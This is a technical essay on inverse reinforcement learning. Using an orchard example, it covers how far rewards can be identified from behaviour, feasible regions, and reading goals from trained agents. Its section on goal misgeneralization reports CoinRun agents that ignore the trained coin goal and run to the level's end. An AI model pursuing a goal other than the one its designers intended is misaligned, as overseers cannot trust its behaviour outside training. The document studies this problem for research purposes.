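Potential shaping is the only ambiguity in the standard softmax model if the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature. This means that two rewards give the same policy if and only if they differ by F(s) − γE[F(s′)] for some F. Kang credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002, and to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who stated it for reinforcement learning in 2021. More recordings from the same world can't reduce this ambiguity, so an observer needs some other kind of information.

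One option is to know the reward of a single action in every state. A well-known economic model of when to replace a bus engine includes the cost of a new engine, so only the rest has to be estimated from the data. In the orchard, an observer who knows that a pear is worth 1 can infer from the 73% that an apple is worth 2. Without such knowledge, economists often set the reward of one action to 0. Kang notes that this excludes no preferences between actions, but it affects how one reads the result. If the reward for pears is 0 by convention, the apple comes out at 1 and the agent seems indifferent to pears.

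Knowing the features can also help, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works out exactly how much for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Two weight vectors produce the same behaviour if and only if the reward given by their difference is a potential-shaping term, apart from events that never happen. In the original orchard world, the reward with weights (1,1) is such a term, so (2,1) and (7,6) produce the same behaviour.

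Putting the mixed bag back in the hall makes the weights unique, because raising both by the same amount now changes the agent's behaviour. The bag contains 0.8 units of fruit and a walk yields 0.9, so raising both weights by 5 adds 4 to the value of the bag and 4.5 to the value of walking. An agent that follows the softmax model walks 59% of the time with weights (2,1) and 70% with weights (7,6).

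They can still be hard to estimate. Even when the difference between the two weights is known, finding their common level with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 41,000 choices in the hall, whereas finding the difference with the same precision takes about 500 choices in the orchard. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by measuring errors in the weights by their effect on the relative values of actions, so errors in hidden directions add nothing to the measured error and errors in nearly hidden ones add little. Like the distance weighted by C, this measure doesn't depend on the basis. The paper proves that the square of the measured error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n recordings.

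The weights are also unique only for the assumed features. Suppose the agent has the weights (2,1) but also finds the walk slightly unpleasant, with a reward of −0.5. It then walks 46% of the time. An observer whose features count only apples and pears must attribute this to the fruit. The only weights that fit both the orchard and the hall are (−3,−4). These weights predict every choice correctly but wrongly imply that the agent dislikes both fruits.

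We can also learn about preferences by watching the same agent under different conditions. In the next table, the mixed bag has its original reward of 1.2, and the two reward functions compared differ by a potential of 5 in the orchard. Both predict the same behaviour in the original world.

| | Walk 0, apple 2, pear 1 | Walk −4.5, apple 7, pear 6 |
|---|---|---|
| picks the apple in the orchard | 73% | 73% |
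| walks, γ = 0.9 | 59% | 59% |
| walks, γ = 0.5 | 42% | 9% |
| walks, γ = 0.9, half of all walks fail | 40% | 6% |

The potential cancels only if the bad experience of walking exactly offsets the extra reward for the fruit, which it doesn't with a different discount factor or a less reliable path. Even then, the rewards are still not fully determined. Adding the same amount to the rewards for walking and for taking the bag changes nothing in any of these rows, because the agent always has to do one or the other.

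Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn the split between reward and potential from one environment. It trains a classifier, with separate parts for the reward and the potential, to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from an imitator's. Kang shows that, in a deterministic world, perfect training would recover only the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities, which one can get by counting its choices. To turn this into a reward, the true reward must depend on the state alone, and the possible moves must connect the states in a suitable way. If either condition fails, or if the world is not deterministic or training is imperfect, the ambiguity returns.

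### Feasible regions of weights

An observer can avoid assuming a particular kind of randomness by assuming that the demonstrator always takes one of the best actions. Each choice then gives an inequality instead of an exact difference. If the agent takes action a when it could have taken b, its weights must satisfy

w·(ψ(s,a) − ψ(s,b)) ≥ 0

where ψ belongs to the demonstrator's policy. The weights that satisfy all these inequalities form the feasible region. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use such regions to study how a person should teach a reward to a machine. They measure the remaining ambiguity as the region's volume, counting only weight vectors of length 1 or less.

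An agent that picks an apple instead of a pear shows that w₁ ≥ w₂, which leaves half of the disc of possible weights. If the hall also has a mixed bag and the agent walks past it to get an apple, this adds the inequality 0.5w₁ ≥ 0.4w₂ and leaves 48% of the disc. Watching the agent repeat these choices does not narrow the possible weights further.

A second orchard that offers one apple or three pears is much more informative. An agent with the weights (2,1) takes the pears, so 3w₂ ≥ w₁. Together with w₁ ≥ w₂, this leaves 7% of the disc. The agent must therefore like both fruits, unless both weights are zero and every action is equally good. We still can't tell how strongly it wants fruit, because the region contains every positive multiple of (2,1) within the disc.

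Larian and colleagues argue more generally that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, and that other environments can supply the missing inequalities. Their algorithm therefore chooses informative environments first, then chooses feedback within them. With the same amount of feedback, it led to smaller losses in new environments than spreading the feedback evenly.

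The feedback can also include corrections, emergency stops and comparisons between two courses of action. In an example that tested each kind of feedback separately, with five pieces of each, demonstrations left the smallest region, because each demonstrated choice rules out many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best, since they can rank any two courses of action, including ones that a good demonstrator would never choose.

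The volume is convenient for choosing feedback, but it depends on the basis. If the features count fruit and pears instead of apples and pears, the same two orchards leave 9% of the disc instead of 7%. The inequalities convert exactly between bases, so a change of basis does not affect whether a given reward is feasible.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Both approaches assume that the demonstrator acts on correct values. An agent that is still learning doesn't, and fitting a softmax model to its choices can make a lack of knowledge look like a lack of interest. Suppose an agent with the weights (2,1) starts with estimates of zero for both fruits. At first it picks at random. It picks the apple 62% of the time once its estimates reach half their final size, and eventually 73% of the time. An observer who fits weights at each stage would see the length of the weight vector grow from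 0 to its final value, and might conclude that the agent had come to care more about fruit.

Filos and colleagues allow for imperfect demonstrators by treating each recording as nearly optimal for "some task". That task need not be the one the demonstrator had in mind, which is fine for a learner that only needs useful behaviour to copy, but not for an observer who wants to know the demonstrator's preferences.

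A feasible region can even exclude the true weights. The agent in the hall whose weights changed from (2,1) to (1,2) kept taking the mixed bag until it had relearned its successor features. Suppose an observer watches it during this period, and some episodes start in the orchard, where it picks pears. An observer who assumes the agent is acting optimally will infer that w₂ ≥ w₁ because it picks pears, and that 0.4w₁ ≥ 0.5w₂ because it takes the bag instead of walking to a pear. Only negative weights satisfy both, such as (−1,−0.9). The feasible region covers less than 2% of the disc, so the ambiguity appears very small even though the true weights lie outside the region.

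An observer who knows that the agent is learning can assume only that each change in its policy is an improvement. The inequality then compares the successor features of the new policy with those of the old one. The agent's switch from apples to the bag gives 0.4w₂ ≥ 0.5w₁, and its later switch from the bag to walking and picking a pear gives 0.5w₂ ≥ 0.4w₁. The true weights (1,2) satisfy both inequalities, so the region they leave contains the right answer, though it is much larger. The inequalities would fail if the agent sometimes changed its policy for the worse, as agents often do while exploring.

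## What a recovered reward says about what the agent pursues

An observer with access to the agent's network can read its Q-values directly instead of inferring them from its choices. If the observer also knows the policy, the discount factor and the dynamics exactly, only one reward function is consistent with those Q-values. Changing the feature basis changes the weights but not this reward. However, experiments with trained agents show that an agent can pursue something other than the recovered reward.

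### What exact values determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a slightly weaker result for rewards that may depend on the next state. Suppose the path from the hall leads with equal probability to a grove of apple trees or a grove of pear trees. One agent gets 1 for arriving among apple trees and −1 for arriving among pear trees, while another gets 0 for either. Their Q-values are the same because the first agent's arrival rewards also average to zero. Rewards with the same Q-values can differ only in how they divide the same average among the possible next states, so rewards of the form r(s,a) can't differ at all.

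The difference between the two agents' rewards matters if the world changes. If the path now always leads to the apple trees, the first agent earns 1 for the walk and the second earns nothing. Skalse and colleagues show that the old Q-values are compatible with any expected reward for an action whose transition probabilities have changed.

The result also requires the right policy and discount factor. A wrong assumption about either can produce a reward for walking that doesn't exist:

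| Assumption | Recovered reward for walking |
|---|---|
| picks apples, γ = 0.9 (correct) | 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0 |
| picks pears, γ = 0.9 | 1.8 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| tosses a coin, γ = 0.9 | 1.8 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.45 |
| picks apples, γ = 0.5 | 1.8 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.8 |
| picks apples, γ = 0.99 | 1.8 − 0.99 × 2 = −0.18 |

Each of these rewards reproduces the Q-values exactly under its own assumption, so a perfect fit can't reveal that the assumption is wrong. The observer has to check the assumed policy against the actions the agent picks, and take the discount factor from the training settings.

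*The Policy Cliff* (2025) shows that any continuous function Q is the optimal Q-function of some reward, namely Q(s,a) minus the discounted average of the highest Q-value in the next state. Suppose an untrained network outputs 0.3 for walking, −0.5 for the apple and 0.4 for the pear. An agent that always takes the action with the highest output behaves optimally for rewards of 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.06, −0.5 and 0.4. Finding a reward is therefore no evidence that the agent has a goal. Recovering the same reward for an apple in many different orchards would be better evidence, because random outputs would be unlikely to produce that result.

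### Approximate values and unvisited states

Trained networks give only approximate values. If Δ(s,a) is the error in the estimated Q-value, the recovered reward is off by

Δ(s,a) − γE[Δ(s′,a′)]

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) derives this expression for the Bellman error. With γ = 0.9, if every value is too high by 1, most of the error cancels and the recovered reward is too high by only 0.1, except at the last step of an episode. If the errors alternate between 1 and −1 at successive steps, they add up and the reward is off by 1.9.

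The errors matter more when γ is close to 1, because values are then much larger than rewards. An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 100 when γ = 0.99. Errors of 1% in its values can put the recovered reward anywhere from about −1 to 3.

Gaps in the training data can also make a recovered reward wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the data lack a transition the policy would make, infinitely many value functions satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the transitions that are included. Suppose an agent's data include the walk and its reward of 0, but end before it picks a fruit. Values of 9 for walking and 10 for the apple then satisfy the equation exactly, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The recovered reward is correct for the walk and five times too high for the apple.

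When an agent acts on its Q-values, the reward recovered for something it has never seen is still informative. If the network happens to output 3 for picking a plum, the agent will take the plum over a lower-valued apple. The recovered reward of 3 correctly describes this choice, even though the agent was never rewarded for picking a plum.

### When the critic and the policy disagree

Many agents don't act on their value estimates. In actor–critic methods, one network, the critic, learns to predict future reward, and another, the actor, learns the policy. The critic's estimates guide the actor during training, but the actor chooses the actions, so deleting the critic after training wouldn't change the agent's behaviour.

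Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent's actor and critic can learn different goals. They studied goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues something other than the training reward. Their main experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

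The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin, although it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

To see what the critic had learned, they compared its output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stayed there or come back. Instead, in all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

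Running the Bellman equation backwards on this critic would put a reward at the end wall. This would differ from the training reward, which was for the coin, and would poorly describe the actor, which kept running to the right. The calculation would also give only the average reward for the actions the policy takes, because this critic estimates the value of states, not of separate actions. In the orchard, a state value of 2 for an agent that picks only apples contains no information about the reward for pears.

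The experiment involved one game and one type of network, so it doesn't show how often critics and actors disagree. An agent that chooses actions by ψ·w has no separate actor, so this disagreement can't arise, but the agent could still confuse the coin with the wall. The coin and the end wall always occur together in training, so if each has its own feature, the weights (10, 0) and (0, 10) fit equally well. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem for Langosco and colleagues' agents.

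*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can come close to the highest average reward and still have the wrong goal, because the levels that expose the error may be too rare to affect the average much. In theory, training that minimizes the worst expected shortfall over all levels rules this out. In grid worlds, practical versions of this training were more robust than ordinary randomization, though they didn't always find the policy the theory calls for.

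### Reading goals from trained agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history. They trained 298 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents were trained on one goal, and others were then trained on a new one. The researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes with both objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first.

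Training did not require the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, fitted to the agent's choices in three quarters of the object pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents often kept valuing features of their first goal after training on the second.

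In their model of this process, an object's value is φ·Sw, where φ lists its colour and shape, w changes during training, and the matrix S describes how easily agents learn each feature. This factorization is also not unique, because one can rotate w and adjust S to compensate, so they restrict S to a triangular form. In the simplest case, where S is the identity matrix, each stage of training makes the smallest change to w that raises the value of that stage's goal to a fixed level.

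Suppose that level is 4 and the features are red, black and cross. Training on red crosses gives the weights (2, 0, 2). A black cross is then worth 2, so training on black crosses adds 1 to the weights for black and cross, which gives (2, 1, 3). A red cross is now worth 5 and a black cross 4. The simplified model predicts that the agent will prefer a red cross, even though it was last rewarded for reaching black ones. The latest reward function would then be a poor guide to the agent's goal.

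The full model, with 57 fitted parameters shared by all the agents, predicted choices better than alternatives such as one that used only the last goal. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. The model's weights summarise behaviour; the researchers did not find them inside a network. Each training sequence had only one random seed.

It is harder to identify what an agent pursues by looking inside it. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned, and it did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can realize a goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable from their internals. However, the result concerns raw parameters, which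 can differ greatly between networks that compute the same function. Running the networks on the same inputs should have separated the two tasks easily.

A policy is easier to read when researchers keep it simple. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree. The agent solved a grid world in which the goal was always in the top right corner, but its tree showed that it hadn't learned to look for the goal. After training with random positions for the goal and the lava it had to avoid, the agent solved those worlds too, and its policy remained readable.

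Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined both approaches for a language model that had to reach a goal square in a grid. They could decode the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the agent's planned moves, from the model's internal activations. In grids with a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Decoding the goal's position alone would not have revealed this attraction to keys.

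### Expected and intended outcomes

Even a correct Q-function may not determine which outcomes the agent expects. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues this with an example in which two actions lead from a start state to different states, each with a best available reward of 2. The start state's value is 2 whichever action the agent plans to take, so we can't infer the plan from that value.

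The same happens in the orchard if an apple and a pear are both worth 2. Walking is worth 1.8 whether the successor features are (0.9, 0) or (0, 0.9). The recovered reward for walking is 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0 in both cases, so the Q-function determines the reward but not which fruit the agent expects. An observer who knew the dynamics and how the agent breaks ties could calculate the correct successor features. But those features would describe what will happen, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect.

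Yau and colleagues therefore record expectations during training. Their "belief map" H(s,a) is a table of expected future visits to each state and action, much like the successor representation. Every time the agent updates a Q-value, it makes the matching update to H:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α(1_{s,a} + γH(s′,a*) − H(s,a))

Here α is the learning rate, 1_{s,a} is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 elsewhere, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. If Q and H both start at zero, multiplying H by the rewards gives exactly the current Q-values throughout training.

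For example, suppose the agent learns from the original rewards with a learning rate of 0.5, and it twice walks and then picks an apple. Its Q-value for walking is now 0.45, and H predicts 0.225 apples, which at 2 each gives 0.45. The agent will actually get 0.9 discounted apples, so H's prediction is too low, but it correctly shows where the Q-value came from.

Yau and colleagues used the belief map to explain why a blackjack agent trained on a small, fixed set of past games played poorly. It stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated the risk of going over 21. Simulating its future games would not have shown this mistaken belief. H and Q match exactly only when they are stored in tables. With neural networks, the belief map is an approximation, and the researchers warn that it could misrepresent an agent's intention.

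Expecting an outcome is also different from intending it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good, had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Suppose an agent leaves a hall and walks through mud to get an apple. Staying in the hall would have been just as good if it also yielded the apple, but not if it only yielded muddy shoes. The agent therefore intended only the apple, though it expected both outcomes. Successor features include both, so one needs the rewards to tell which the agent intended.

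### Changing the weights

The best argument for reading w as the agent's values is that changing w changes what the agent does, if it picks the action with the highest ψ·w. In the orchard, changing the weights from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1) makes it pick pears. This also makes apples less attractive wherever they occur, so we can predict many new choices from one small edit. Changing the prediction ψ for a single action also affects behaviour, but only where that action is available.

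This argument needs a description of the edit that doesn't depend on the basis. Setting "the weight on pears" to zero has different effects in the two bases used so far, while lowering the reward for an apple by 1.5 has the same effect in both:

| | Apples and pears | Fruit and pears |
|---|---|---|
| before the edit | (2, 1): apple 2, pear 1 | (2, −1): apple 2, pear 1 |
| set the second weight to zero | (2, 0): apple 2, pear 0 | (2, 0): apple 2, pear 2 |
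| lower the reward for an apple by 1.5 | (0.5, 1): apple 0.5, pear 1 | (0.5, 0.5): apple 0.5, pear 1 |

Adding Δw to the weights changes the reward of an event by φ·Δw and the value of an action by ψ·Δw. Under a change of basis A, the edit becomes A⁻ᵀΔw, and these products stay the same for the same reason that φ·w does. The causal claim is therefore about the rewards of events, and w is one way of storing them.

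The agent's response also depends on ψ, so it can be unexpected even when w works as described. The predictions in ψ may be outdated, like those that led the agent in the hall to take the mixed bag, or training may have fitted only the product ψ·w.

Parts of a network other than the reward weights can also steer an agent. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies an agent that moves towards states whose internal representations resemble that of its goal. When the researchers replaced the representations of all states in one room with the negative of the goal's, the agent found routes that avoided the room. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decodes a puzzle-solving agent's plans from its activations and changes its behaviour by adding vectors to them. In one agent, these edits worked very well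 at the first layer, even though the plans were easier to decode at later layers, so decoding accuracy is an imperfect guide to where an edit will have an effect.

### Five tests

Several checks can support or undermine the claim that φ·w describes what an agent values. Each can miss errors that another would catch.

| Test | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| state the rewards of named events | signs and zeros due only to the basis | a policy that ignores these rewards |
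| retrain with other seeds and align the features | differences beyond a linear mixture | mistakes that all seeds share |
| check the Bellman error of each coordinate | entries of ψ that don't predict their features | collapsed features |
| measure the residual on held-out rewards | rewards outside the span | errors in ψ |
| intervene on w | weights that don't affect behaviour | wrongly labelled features |

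The list of named events should include some in which things that always occurred together in training appear apart, such as a coin away from the wall. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A list with only yellow lines would not have shown that colour mattered more than shape.

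To compare two training runs with different seeds, one can record both agents' features on the same events and fit a matrix M by linear regression so that φ₂ ≈ Mφ₁. If the fit is good on new events, Mᵀw₂ expresses the second agent's weights in the first agent's basis. The regression should also be run from φ₂ to φ₁, because a good fit in one direction doesn't show that the features are equivalent. For example, if the second agent's only feature is the reward itself, the first agent's features can predict it perfectly but can't be recovered from it. Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that the interpretation of the weights is right, since the CoinRun agents ignored the coin consistently across seeds.

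The error to check is each coordinate of the vector ψ − φ − γP^πψ. Checking only the Q-values would miss errors orthogonal to w, such as predicting (2, −2) for picking an apple. Even when the vector error is small, ψ can be inaccurate. When Fujimoto and colleagues trained value functions on a million steps of the policy's own behaviour, the method that directly minimized the Bellman error had the smallest Bellman errors but less accurate values than a standard iterative method. Comparing ψ with the discounted amounts of fruit that the agent goes on to collect is therefore a useful further check.

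The held-out residual is r − φ·w on events not used to fit w. In CoinRun, suppose the weights put the whole reward of 10 on the end wall. New levels with the coin in its usual place would give a residual of zero, while moving the coin would give a residual of 10 at the coin and −10 at the wall. The choice of held-out events therefore matters more than their number.

**Interventions.** An observer who edits the weights should state in advance how the edit changes the rewards of events and which choices should follow. If the weights belong to a critic that plays no part in choosing actions, the edit won't change the agent's choices. An edit that changes no rewards is a useful control. For example, adding (1, 1, −1) to the weights on apples, pears and all fruit should leave the agent's choices the same. If they change, the entries of ψ are not correct predictions of the features. Even if the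 agent responds exactly as predicted, the feature that seems to count apples may count red objects instead, and only a test with a red object that isn't an apple would reveal this.
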